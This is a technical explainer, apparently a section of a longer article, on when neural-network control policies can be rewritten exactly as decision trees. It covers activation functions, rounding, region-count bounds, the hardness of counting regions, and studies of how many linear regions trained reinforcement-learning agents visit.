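Whether a policy has such units often depends on a default setting. For observations that are lists of numbers, PPO in Stable-Baselines3 uses two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, while SAC uses two of 256 ReLUs to match the original SAC paper, according to Stable-Baselines3's *SAC*. If the car were trained with both algorithms on default settings, the SAC policy could therefore be rewritten exactly but the PPO policy could not. With image observations, the PPO policy can also be rewritten exactly. Tanh is still the listed default, but it isn't used, because the convolutional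 network uses ReLUs and is followed only by a linear layer. RLlib defaults to tanh for fully connected layers and to ReLU for convolutions.

Users can change the PPO default with one setting, but only before training. Orfanos and Lelis trained ReLU policies with PPO on BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. Policies with only six hidden units scored 297 on average, close to the best result in their comparison, 301.

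### Does every activation function have a tree?

Aytekin's claim about all activation functions would cover tanh policies. But the trees for these policies would have infinitely many branches at each unit, and Aytekin admits that this "might not be a useful result". Monke and colleagues also describe their method as working for general activation functions, but they assume piecewise linear hidden units in their derivation. They note that smooth hidden units can only be approximated, and that the number of regions may then grow too large for a tree.

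Aytekin's claim is true for smooth units only in the sense that any function can be written as an infinite table with one row per input. On a computer the table is finite, because two 32-bit numbers have at most $2^{64}$ combinations, so any policy for the car, with or without tanh units, fits in a table of that many rows. The result for ReLU networks is stronger because one leaf covers a whole region, including inputs nobody has tried.

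Replacing tanh with three straight pieces (−1, then $z$, then 1) gives errors of up to 0.24 per unit, and keeping the error below 0.01 takes about 22 evenly spaced pieces. With 22 pieces per unit, the 128 hidden units of the default PPO network would allow $22^{128}$ patterns, or about $10^{172}$, compared with about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for the same number of ReLUs. This approximation has one advantage over distillation, which is that each unit's maximum error is known, so the weights can be used to calculate a limit on the output error for every input.

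### Layer normalization and attention

Aytekin also describes popular normalization layers as linear. This is correct for batch normalization after training, because it then uses stored averages. But layer normalization isn't linear, because it divides a layer's outputs by their own spread, which differs from input to input. If all the outputs double, so does their spread, and the result stays the same. A linear formula can do this only if its result is constant.

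Attention, the central operation of transformers, prevents an exact rewrite for a similar reason. A transformer turns each piece of its input into a vector and takes weighted averages of these vectors. It computes the weights from the same input, so functions of the input multiply each other. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) describes this as the input helping to construct the transformations that process it.

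Even so, in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) found a linear map that reproduces a language model's output for a single input text. Golden froze the normalization factors, the gates in the activation functions and the attention weights at their values for that text. The remaining computation is linear and reduces to one matrix for each token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results gave the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The method worked on several model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and on a model with 70 billion parameters.

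These matrices don't form a partition, as the example of a single Swish unit shows. Swish, which some of these models use, multiplies $z$ by the smooth gate $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Freezing the gate at its $z = 2$ value of 0.881 gives the rule $0.881z$, which is correct at $z = 2$, where it gives 1.762. At $z = 2.1$ the rule gives 1.850, but the true value is 1.871. The rule's slope is wrong even at $z = 2$, where the true slope is 1.09. With a ReLU, the frozen gate stays correct until the input crosses zero.

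Golden says that the matrices hold only at the input for which they were computed, not at nearby inputs, and that each new text needs new ones. Together, the matrices for all inputs amount to Aytekin's infinite table, computed one row at a time. An exact match at one input is also weak evidence about the model, because infinitely many matrices turn any given nonzero vector into any other. The method's value therefore depends on whether Golden's choice of matrix is informative. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main directions in the matrices corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most", the model's most likely next word, on the output side. Some of the other words had no clear connection to the text.

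### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy passes some of its internal values on to the next time step, so the same observation can lead to different actions. For example, a single memory unit might compute $m_t = \sigma(m_{t-1} + x_t - 1)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $m_0 = 0$. Its memory is 0 after the observations 1 and 0.5, but 1.5 after 3 and 0.5. If the policy's action depends on that difference, a partition of the latest observation alone can't represent the policy.

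Researchers solve this by unrolling the network, which means treating its copies at successive steps as layers of one large network whose input is the whole history of observations. Over two steps, the memory unit above has three possible formulas: $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ if it was on both times, $x_2 - 1$ if it was on only the second time, and 0 if it ended up off. The tree is an exact rewrite on histories of that length, but Monke and colleagues show that its depth is multiplied by the number of steps $T$. $N$ units therefore have $(2^N)^T$ possible on-off patterns. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns in one step and about $10^{301}$ in 100 steps.

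Treating the memory as another input gives a smaller tree. This tree maps the current observation and old memory to the action and new memory, and it has at most $2^N$ patterns, however long the agent acts. But much of what the reader needs to know is then in the memory values, which have no assigned meaning.

Both versions require piecewise linear units, which recurrent policies often lack. Aytekin notes that tanh is a popular choice. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a common recurrent design, also multiplies smooth gates by stored values. Seidel and Borghoff (2025) exclude LSTMs from their method in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 advise users to try frame stacking before a recurrent policy. Frame stacking gives the agent its last few observations as one longer input. An ordinary ReLU network can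 process this input, and that network can be rewritten exactly as a tree.

### Policies that search before acting

Some agents use a network for only part of each decision. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a search algorithm to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. An exact rewrite of the network would give the same evaluations and suggestions but not the chosen move, which also depends on the search and the rules of the game.

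A rewrite can include the search in simple cases. Suppose the car tries out each action in a piecewise linear model of the track, scores the outcomes with a ReLU network and picks the best. Every part of the procedure is piecewise linear, so the procedure has an exact partition. Looking further ahead makes the partition much larger. With four actions and five steps, there are 1,024 action sequences to score, and each needs its own copy of the network.

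A policy that uses search can be rewritten exactly only if the amount of search is fixed in advance. If the agent searches until its time runs out, its action can depend on the speed of the computer as well as the observation. Orfanos and Lelis also note that programs made from ReLU networks can't contain loops such as "while not facing a wall, move to the right".

### Equality in practice

The proofs of equivalence assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The network computes its weighted sums layer by layer, but the tree uses matrices multiplied together beforehand, so their results can differ slightly.

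Rounding errors rarely matter when the action is a number, because neighboring formulas agree on their shared border, so an input that lands on the wrong side still gets almost the same output. With discrete actions, a rounding error might make the tree accelerate where the network brakes, and the two cars could then end up in different places. A shared tie-breaking rule, like the one Chang and colleagues require, settles exact ties but doesn't prevent rounding from changing the choice when two actions are nearly tied.

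Monke and colleagues found that their trees matched the networks' accuracy on every dataset they tried, and they describe the outputs as equal "up to machine precision". But their algorithm builds only the branches that the training data reach. The trees are therefore exact only for the activation patterns in that data, and an input with a new pattern has no leaf until someone adds one.

Rounding differences are also large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verification programs produce, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Even the original network may give different outputs for the same input, which *TAO* (2025) attributes to software and hardware that add numbers in different orders. *TAO* proposes accepting any result within calculated error limits. A proof about the car's exact tree therefore needs a safety margin. If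 it shows that the car always stops at least a meter before a barrier, rounding errors of a millimeter don't matter, but a proof that the car never touches the barrier may fail on a real computer.

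## How many regions can a network have, and how hard is it to count them?

After the algorithm removes the empty branches, the tree has one leaf for each activation region, before any extra splits between actions. The geometry of the input space often rules out most of the $2^{64}$ conceivable activation patterns of 64 hidden units. The number of remaining patterns depends mainly on the number of inputs.

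### One hidden layer

If a policy has two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line. The first line divides the input space into two regions. The second can cross the first and split both regions, for a total of four. The third can cross both earlier lines and split three regions, for a total of seven. The $k$th line adds at most $k$ regions, so 64 lines make at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \cdots + 64) = 2{,}081$ regions.

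With more inputs, the lines become hyperplanes. A new hyperplane adds one region for each piece into which the earlier ones cut it, and counting those pieces is the same problem with one dimension fewer. For $N$ units and $d$ inputs, the maximum is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i},$$

where $\binom{N}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ of the $N$ units. Montúfar and colleagues credit this formula to a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. For 64 units it gives 679,121 regions with four inputs and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ with 17. Once there are as many inputs as units, it gives $2^N$, because the inputs can then switch each unit independently.

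A layer makes the maximum number of regions when its hyperplanes are in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Hanin and Rolnick note that randomly chosen weights have this property, so a one-layer network with random weights reaches the maximum. The car's policy doesn't, because its first two units switch along the same line. Its three units therefore make only four regions with any area instead of seven.

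### How depth can multiply regions

Suppose a policy has one input $x$, a position between 0 and 1, and a layer of two units whose outputs combine to

$$t(x) = 2\,\sigma(x) - 4\,\sigma(x - 0.5).$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the track and falls back to 0 over the second. Positions 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6, as if someone had folded the track in the middle. The next layer receives only $t(x)$, so it treats both halves alike. If it applies the same function again, the output rises and falls twice.

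Ten such layers have 20 units in total and make 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1. A single layer of 20 units can make at most 21 pieces. A car that accelerated when the output was above 0.5 and braked otherwise would switch between accelerating and braking 1,024 times along the track.

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) had already shown that very deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. Montúfar and colleagues improved the result with a folding construction for several inputs. They divide the units of each layer into one group per input, and each group folds its own input several times. With $d$ inputs, a folding layer of $n$ units multiplies the number of regions by $\lfloor n/d \rfloor^d$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The last layer then cuts up the folded space as a single layer would.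 For 64 units and two inputs, this guarantees that some choice of weights gives at least the following numbers of regions:

| Arrangement | Regions |
|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 2,081 |
| Two layers of 32 | 135,424 |
| Four layers of 16 | 35,913,728 |

In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) tightened both the upper and lower bounds on the maximum number of regions. For two layers of 32 units, their formulas put the maximum between 152,881 and 279,841. They also showed that for networks with one input and at least three units in each layer, the maximum is exactly the product of $n + 1$ over all the layers, where $n$ is the number of units in a layer.

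The upper bound uses the fact that a unit that is off outputs zero. In a region where only three first-layer units are on, the second layer receives at most three varying numbers, however many inputs the policy has. It therefore can't cut that region into more pieces than it could if the policy had only three inputs. Later layers can't recover the lost dimensions, so a narrow early layer limits how many regions the whole network can have.

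This loss can make deep networks produce fewer regions than shallow ones. If a policy has at least 64 inputs, a single layer of 64 units can produce all $2^{64}$ patterns, but two layers of 32 units can produce at most 55% of them.

### How many regions typical networks have

The folding construction needs precisely chosen weights. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) illustrates this with a network of $3n + 4$ units whose output is a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and constants removed most of the pieces. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that small enough changes preserve every region, so random weights have some chance of producing such a network. They acknowledged that the chance may be very small.

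Hanin and Rolnick then calculated the average number of regions in a network with random weights. Along a straight line through the input space, this average is proportional to the number of units and the length of the line, regardless of depth. A region on the line ends where some unit's weighted sum crosses zero. For one unit to create many borders, its sum would have to cross zero many times, which requires steep slopes or carefully placed constants. Ordinary random weights rarely produce either, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of borders.

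They tested this on networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. Before training, a line through the origin and a random training image crossed about as many regions as the network had units. The count fell slightly early in training and then rose, but stayed close to the number of units. The typical distance from an input to the nearest border stayed between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, so larger networks have closer borders. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports similar counts throughout training for networks with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 units.

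For the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick proved a limit on the average number of activation regions per unit of volume, measured in any sufficiently large cube:

$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!} \quad \text{if } N \ge d, \qquad 2^N \quad \text{if } N \le d.$$

Here $N$ counts the units in all hidden layers together, and $T$ is a constant that depends on how the weights are distributed. Depth doesn't appear in the formula. The theorem covers networks with one output and no shared weights, which excludes convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for them. It also makes four assumptions about the random weights and constants:

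- The weights have a continuous probability distribution.
- The constants do too, even once the weights are known.
- The slopes of the units' weighted sums are not too large on average.
- The constants do not cluster too tightly around particular values.

Random starting weights usually satisfy all four. Training could break the last two, and Hanin and Rolnick say the theory does not rule this out. To try to push the number of regions up, they trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for random points in a plane, a task that should be easier with more regions. The formula with $T = 1$ predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions. Memorization increased the number, but never beyond a small multiple of the starting value. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of their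 experiments.

These experiments didn't involve agents, but *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) also found that region density in trained policies depends mainly on the number of units.

Hanin and Rolnick mean "surprisingly few" compared with the maximum for deep networks. Their limit still has the number of inputs as an exponent, and $T$ is also raised to that power. With 17 inputs, doubling $T$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the limit by 131,072.

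### Is the tree's size really polynomial?

Chang and colleagues prove that the size of their tree grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, and they describe the conversion as computationally practical. Their proof uses the one-layer formula to bound how many regions the first hidden layer can cut the input space into, then how many the second can cut each of those regions into, and so on.

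The tree must then find the action with the highest score. Each comparison eliminates one action, so $k$ actions need at most $k - 1$ comparisons on any path. If the policy has $H$ hidden layers with widths $n_1, \dots, n_H$, the number of nodes is at most

$$2^{k}\,\prod_{l=1}^{H}\,\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n_l}{i}.$$

When the layers are much wider than the input, each sum is close to $n_l^d/d!$. If all layers have width $n$, the limit then grows like $n^{dH}$. The paper's simplified formula has a slightly larger exponent because it also includes the input and output layers. The limit is polynomial in $n$ only if the numbers of inputs, hidden layers and actions are all fixed.

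For a policy with two wide hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the limit on the number of regions by $2^{2d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This factor is 16 for MountainCar, which has two inputs, and about 17 billion for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, which has 10,000 inputs, the factor has 6,021 digits.

The polynomial approximation fails for an image policy with layers of ordinary width. With 64 units and 10,000 inputs, $n^d/d!$ is far less than one, while the exact sum is $2^{64}$. The following table therefore uses the exact sums. It compares the upper limit on the number of regions for a policy with two hidden layers of 64 units, before any splits between actions, with the value of the one-layer formula for 128 units. Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that the average number of regions over the whole input space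 is at most this second value.

| Inputs | Limit from Chang and colleagues' proof | One-layer formula for 128 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,330,561 | 8,257 |
| 17 | about $4 \times 10^{30}$ | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 10,000 | about $3 \times 10^{38}$ | about $3 \times 10^{38}$ |

A computer can easily store a tree of either size with two inputs, but with 17 inputs even the smaller tree is too large to store. Each leaf needs at least 18 numbers for its formula, so $7 \times 10^{20}$ leaves would fill about 50 billion one-terabyte disks.

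The theorem is still useful for small control problems. It shows that a policy with few inputs has a tree much smaller than the number of conceivable patterns, which doubles with every added unit. The difference is large for the problems on which Chang and colleagues tested their method, which have two and four inputs. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a manageable tree for a robot with dozens of sensors or an agent that takes images as input.

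### Counting regions without building the tree

It would help to know the size of a rewrite before trying to build it. How hard this is depends on what counts as a region. Stargalla and colleagues arrange their six definitions so that each gives a count at least as large as the next:

1. Activation regions, including infinitely thin ones.
2. Activation regions that are not infinitely thin.
3. Convex regions, meaning the smallest number of convex pieces that fit together face to face, with one linear formula in each.
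4. Connected regions with one formula, excluding their borders.
5. Connected regions with one formula, including their borders, so that two areas can count as one region if a thin slice joins them.
6. All the places where the network uses the same formula, even if they are not connected.

Definitions 1 and 2 depend on the network's units, while definitions 3 to 6 depend only on the function it computes.

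Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for #P-hard problems, and most researchers believe none exists.

The one-layer formula is quick to evaluate, but it gives the exact count only for hyperplanes in general position. The hard cases are arrangements with many coincidences. Suppose a policy has three inputs, and its units test whether $x_1 > x_2$, $x_2 > x_3$ and $x_3 > x_1$. The formula gives eight regions, but only six have any volume, one for each way to order three different numbers. When there are many inputs and the units compare only some pairs of them, the count depends on which pairs they compare, which makes counting hard. Random weights don't produce such coincidences,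 so the formula should give the right count for most one-layer policies.

With two or more hidden layers, even some questions much simpler than counting regions become hard. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete under definitions 3 to 6. A fast algorithm for this problem would also solve thousands of others that researchers consider intractable, such as satisfiability. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes a logical formula true.

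Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning any such formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The network adds up three things:

- a small positive constant;
- a penalty that is zero when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and negative otherwise;
- a further penalty for each part of the formula that the inputs fail to satisfy.

A final ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the output is positive only close to an assignment that makes the formula true. If no such assignment exists, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one region; otherwise it has more than one.

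For policies, this means that no fast algorithm can always determine whether a network with two hidden layers applies a single linear rule to every observation, unless P = NP (unless every problem with easily checked solutions also has a fast algorithm). Stargalla and colleagues also show that it is hard to decide whether two such networks compute the same function. For networks with one hidden layer, fast algorithms exist for both problems.

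Approximate counting is also hard. For networks with $n$ inputs and at least three hidden layers, it is NP-hard to estimate the number of regions to within a guaranteed factor smaller than $2^n + 1$. For two hidden layers, hardness has been proved for a somewhat smaller factor that still grows almost exponentially with $n$.

These results on approximation concern the number of pieces left after leaves with the same formula have merged, which matters to anyone who hopes that a huge tree represents a simple policy. They don't cover activation regions, and it is easy to tell whether a network has more than one activation region, since a single nonzero weight in the first layer is enough. The results therefore don't prove that estimating the size of the standard tree is hard.

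Exact counting needs little memory, however. Under definition 1, an algorithm can go through all $2^N$ patterns, use linear programs to check whether any observation has each pattern, and count those that pass. It doesn't have to store the regions, so its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Stargalla and colleagues prove similar results for definitions 2 and 6. But checking every pattern for a network with 64 units would take more than 500,000 years at a million patterns per second.

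All these hardness results describe the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are very different from trained policies. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for trained networks, which seem to have fewer regions.

### Easy questions about an enormous tree

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions, such as how few inputs must change to alter the result. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, three kinds of question are strictly easier to answer for a generalized form of decision tree than for ReLU networks.

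That result is about trees that test one yes-or-no feature at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to oblique trees with continuous inputs. Oblique trees can also make some questions easier to answer. To find the smallest change in position and velocity that would make the car brake, a program can find the nearest point in each braking leaf and choose the closest. The calculation for each leaf is simple, and the total time is proportional to the number of leaves.

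"Easy" here means fast relative to the size of the tree, which may be exponentially larger than the network. For example, the satisfiability network for a formula with 20 variables has 80 units for the penalty on inputs other than 0 and 1, one unit for each part of the formula and one unit in the second layer. The 80 penalty units switch at 0, 0.5 and 1 on each input, so they divide each input into four intervals and the whole space into $4^{20}$ regions, more than a trillion.

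Once the tree is built, anyone can tell whether the logical formula has a solution by looking for a leaf whose own formula isn't zero. If there is no solution, the tree has more than a trillion leaves, all containing zero. The rewrite makes the final check trivial, but the hard computation now happens while building the tree.

No algorithm can quickly turn every ReLU network into a small tree unless P = NP, because such an algorithm would also solve satisfiability quickly. Conversion can still save time when the tree is small and is used repeatedly. In Chang and colleagues' verification problems, for example, the software checks several time steps at once and needs a copy of the policy for each, so a simpler form of the policy helps at every step.

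## How many regions do trained agents have and visit?

Researchers have studied how many regions a trained policy has, and how many of them the agent enters, mainly by following agents through their environments and counting regions along the way. The formulas for random and worst-case networks don't give either number.

In the most detailed study, Cohan and colleagues asked whether training makes regions denser where the agent spends its time. This seems likely, because many small regions around the agent's usual path would let it adjust its actions more finely.

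The agents learned to move four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant, and Swimmer, which is a chain of links in a fluid. They were trained using PPO, with ReLUs in place of the library's default tanh units. The policy networks had 18 different shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers. Each shape was trained from five random seeds for two million time steps.

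### Counting borders along a path

An agent's observations form a series of points in the input space. Cohan and colleagues joined consecutive points with straight segments and calculated exactly where each segment crosses a border. The weighted sum of a first-layer unit changes linearly along a segment, so it crosses zero at most once. These crossings cut the segment into pieces. Within each piece the first layer's pattern is fixed, so the weighted sum of each second-layer unit is also linear there and can add at most one more cut. The same step works for every later layer. Unlike testing sample points, this method can't miss a small region that a segment crosses.

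The speed-limit policy with three hidden units is a short example. Suppose the vehicle goes from position 0 and velocity 2 to position 3 and velocity 0, so that $p = 3u$ and $v = 2 - 2u$.

- The weighted sum of $h_1$ is $2 + u$, which stays positive.
- The weighted sum of $h_2$ is $3u - 1$, so this unit switches on at $u = 1/3$.
- The weighted sum of $h_3$ is $1 + u$ up to that point and $3 - 5u$ after it, so this unit switches off at $u = 0.6$.

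The segment therefore crosses two borders and passes through three regions. If the vehicle went back along the same line, it would make four crossings, or transitions, in total but still visit only three unique regions. Region density is the number of crossings divided by the product of the path length and the number of hidden units. Here it is $2/(3 \times 3.6)$, or about 0.19, and the return trip doesn't change it.

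Cohan and colleagues measured two kinds of path. The fixed path comes from the fully trained agent, and they applied it to every earlier version of the network to see how the regions around it changed. The current path is the one the agent takes at a given stage of training.

### What training changes

On HalfCheetah, the number of crossings along the fixed path, and therefore the region density along it, rose gradually by about 50% during training. This is a modest change given that the agent learned to run in that time.

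The density of region crossings along the current policy's path fell during training because the path's length grew faster than the number of crossings, which started near zero and rose quickly before leveling off. The path lengthens as the robot goes from barely moving to running, which takes its joints through a wide range of angles and speeds. Cohan and colleagues suspect that unstructured early exploration and the starting weights raise the early density. Their PPO networks start with all constants at zero, so every first-layer border passes through the origin, and a short path nearby can cross many of them.

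The number of units mattered far more than their arrangement. When Cohan and colleagues divided the densities by the number of units, all 18 network shapes agreed to within about 30%, though deeper networks had slightly higher values. Doubling the units therefore roughly doubles the crossings, which is consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's theory for random weights.

Another test used infinite lines, each through the origin and a randomly chosen point on the trained agent's path. These lines crossed about one border per unit throughout training. Geometry explains this for networks with one hidden layer, because a straight line crosses each unit's flat border exactly once unless the two are parallel. The result is therefore informative only for the deeper networks, whose borders bend.

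Surprisingly, the density of regions along paths produced by random actions was in the same range as along the trained agent's path, and it fell only slightly during training. Cohan and colleagues conclude that training mostly fine-tunes the policy instead of making it much more complex along the agent's path. Someone reading a rewritten policy therefore can't use small regions to identify the situations that matter most to the agent.

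Cohan's earlier study of the car task had suggested the opposite. In plots of the two-dimensional input space, the regions looked finer near the station and along the car's path. The later study measured density directly on harder tasks, so it is better evidence about locomotion, but it doesn't rule out that regions concentrate in small problems.

### Other algorithms, tasks and networks

Cohan and colleagues repeated the measurements in four other settings:

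- **SAC.** On the same four robots, density started high, dropped quickly and then rose as it had with PPO. They suggest two causes for the early peak: different starting weights, and SAC's bonus for random actions, which shrinks during training. By the end, the fixed, current and random-action paths again had similar densities.
- **LunarLander.** This task ends with a landing, so the agent doesn't repeat a gait. Density along the fixed path still rose gradually. Density along the current path didn't fall, because the path soon stopped growing.
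- **Value networks.** The regions of PPO's critic developed in much the same way as the policy's.
- **Behavior cloning.** New networks learned to copy trained PPO agents from 500 recorded episodes. They showed no general rise in density, and their paths were much shorter and crossed far fewer borders, although Cohan and colleagues had tuned them to earn similar rewards.

The last result suggests that two policies can perform about equally well with quite different partitions. The partitions may differ because a reinforcement learner forms its regions while it still behaves badly and then has to adapt them, whereas a cloned network is trained on good behavior from the start. But the cloned networks also had different starting weights, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

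Cohan and colleagues list several limits. Most of their tasks involve a repeated gait, they tested only two reinforcement learning algorithms, and they report average densities, which hide variation between paths. Their agents also rescaled observations with running averages, and the results might differ without this step. Density is the number of crossings per unit of distance, so it also changes with the units used to measure a joint's speed. The trend along one fixed path is therefore more meaningful than a comparison between Ant and Swimmer.

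### How many patterns an agent uses

The number of border crossings overstates how many rules an agent applies. For two-layer policies with 32 to 128 units, the fixed HalfCheetah path crossed roughly 10,000 to 50,000 borders. A standard HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 time steps, so the agent can act in at most 1,000 regions. If the path covers one episode, it crosses an average of roughly 10 to 50 borders between one observation and the next, and the agent never acts in most of the regions in between.

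Orfanos and Lelis counted only the patterns that occurred while the agent was acting. They trained policies with 32 hidden units on eight tasks and ran each for 100 episodes. They report the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns, which the last column converts to approximate counts:

| Task | What the agent controls | Logarithm | Patterns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | a chain of links in a fluid | 7.6 | 190 |
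| Pendulum | a pole that it must balance upright | 8.0 | 260 |
| Walker2D | a two-legged robot | 8.4 | 340 |
| Reacher | an arm that must touch a target | 9.0 | 510 |
| Hopper | a one-legged robot | 9.4 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah | a running robot | 11.0 | 2,050 |
| Ant | a four-legged robot | 11.1 | 2,200 |
| BipedalWalker | a two-legged robot | 12.3 | 5,040 |

With 32 units there are $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) conceivable patterns, and even the BipedalWalker agent used only about one in 850,000 of them. The tasks rank in much the same order as in Cohan and colleagues' crossing counts, with HalfCheetah and Ant well above Walker and Swimmer.

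The comparison with $2^{32}$ exaggerates how selective the agents are, because many patterns are geometrically impossible. Pendulum has three inputs, so if the network's 32 units formed a single layer, it could have at most 5,489 regions, and the agent would have used about 5% of that maximum. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 3 billion. The agent still used a tiny fraction of that, though its network may have had fewer regions than the maximum.

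The counts also depend on how long the agents ran. A standard Reacher episode has 50 steps, so 100 episodes give 5,000 observations, about ten for each pattern. More episodes might well reveal more patterns. Orfanos and Lelis don't report how the count grew from episode to episode, which would show whether it was close to its final value.

They also use the logarithms to estimate how deep a tree would be without its unused branches. A perfectly balanced tree with 5,040 leaves has about 12 levels. A real tree may be less balanced, and some of its paths could be much longer, up to the full 32 tests.

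### Why agents visit so few regions

The simplest reason is that a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment traces a one-dimensional path from each starting state. Straight segments cross more region borders as they get longer and as the network gets more units, but adding inputs doesn't by itself multiply the crossings. Different starting states and random actions spread the paths out, while a repeated gait brings the agent back to places it has already been. Cohan and colleagues attribute the many repeat visits late in HalfCheetah's training to its gait.

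The environment also restricts the observations. Pendulum's three inputs are the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's speed of rotation. The first two always lie on a circle, so every possible observation lies on the surface of a cylinder. The network also assigns actions to points inside and outside the cylinder, but no agent will ever observe those points.

Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, proved a more general result. If an action consists of $d_a$ numbers, the states that an agent can attain shortly after a given state lie close to a surface with at most $2d_a + 1$ dimensions, however many inputs the policy has. Three things determine this number:

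- Each of the $d_a$ parts of the action pushes the state in one direction.
- The pushes change as the state moves, which adds up to $d_a$ further directions.
- The state also drifts along one curve without any action.

The proof assumes a deterministic environment in continuous time and an extremely wide policy with one hidden layer of smooth units. It approximates this policy as a linear function of its weights and covers only a short time after the starting state.

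Tiwari and colleagues then estimated the dimension of the states that trained agents visited in four standard robot tasks. Each estimate was below $2d_a + 1$ and far below the number of inputs. They also built a system with one action and three to ten state variables. Suitable controls can drive this system to any state, but the states that 1,000 randomly chosen policies reached had an estimated dimension of at most three.

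A low-dimensional surface passes through fewer linear regions than the full space contains. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) shows that the number of regions on such a surface doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs. That paper covers data such as images of faces, not agents. Tiwari and colleagues didn't count regions, and their smooth networks don't have any. Linking these two results to the small counts in the table is therefore an inference.

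For HalfCheetah, the limit of $2d_a + 1$ is also too high to explain much. The robot has six joints to control, so the limit is 13 dimensions instead of 17. A flat 13-dimensional slice through a single layer of 32 units can still cross about 810 million regions, while the agent used 2,050. A flat three-dimensional slice can cross at most 5,489, more than any agent in the table used. The repeated gait and the limited number of observations probably explain more of the difference than the theorem does.

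### Inactive units and loss of plasticity

Units that never switch also reduce the number of visited regions. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) called a unit dormant if its average output, divided by the average for its layer, was at or below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, a dormant ReLU was off for every sampled input.

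They studied DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm whose network estimates the value of each action so that the agent can pick the best one. On Atari video games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. The same happened with SAC on simulated robots. To find the cause, they trained image classifiers and found that the number of dormant units fell when the labels were fixed but jumped each time the labels were shuffled. DQN has a similar problem because it learns from its own estimates, which keep changing.

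Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units tended to stay dormant, and that agents performed just as well when these units were removed during training. A tree that covers only visited states can therefore skip the tests for units that are off in all of those states. An exact rewrite can skip a unit's test only if the linear-program check shows that the unit is off for every input.

Researchers care about dormant units mainly because of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning when its data or targets change. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) connect plasticity directly to activation regions. They track each unit's firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which it is on. A unit with a rate near 0% or 100% rarely separates one input from another, so it adds almost no region borders where the data lie.

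They also define an effective number of regions that takes into account how often each one occurs. If $q_r$ is the share of inputs in region $r$, this number is

$$2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_r q_r \log_2 q_r.$$

Four regions with equal shares of the inputs give an effective number of 4. If one region contains 97% of the inputs and the others 1% each, the effective number is only 1.18. The entropy $H$ can't exceed the sum of the units' individual entropies. A unit that is on half the time adds at most one bit to that sum, while one that is on for 1% of inputs adds at most 0.08 bits, so twelve units of the second kind allow less variety than one of the first.

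Robine and colleagues measured firing rates in Rainbow DQN, an improved version of DQN, on Atari games. Almost all units in the original agent fired very rarely. Adding layer normalization raised the rates somewhat. They then gave most hidden units an adjustable offset that kept them on for about half of the inputs. Of the four versions of the agent, this one scored best in four of six games and tied for best in the other two. The improved agents are harder to rewrite exactly because layer normalization means they are no longer piecewise linear.

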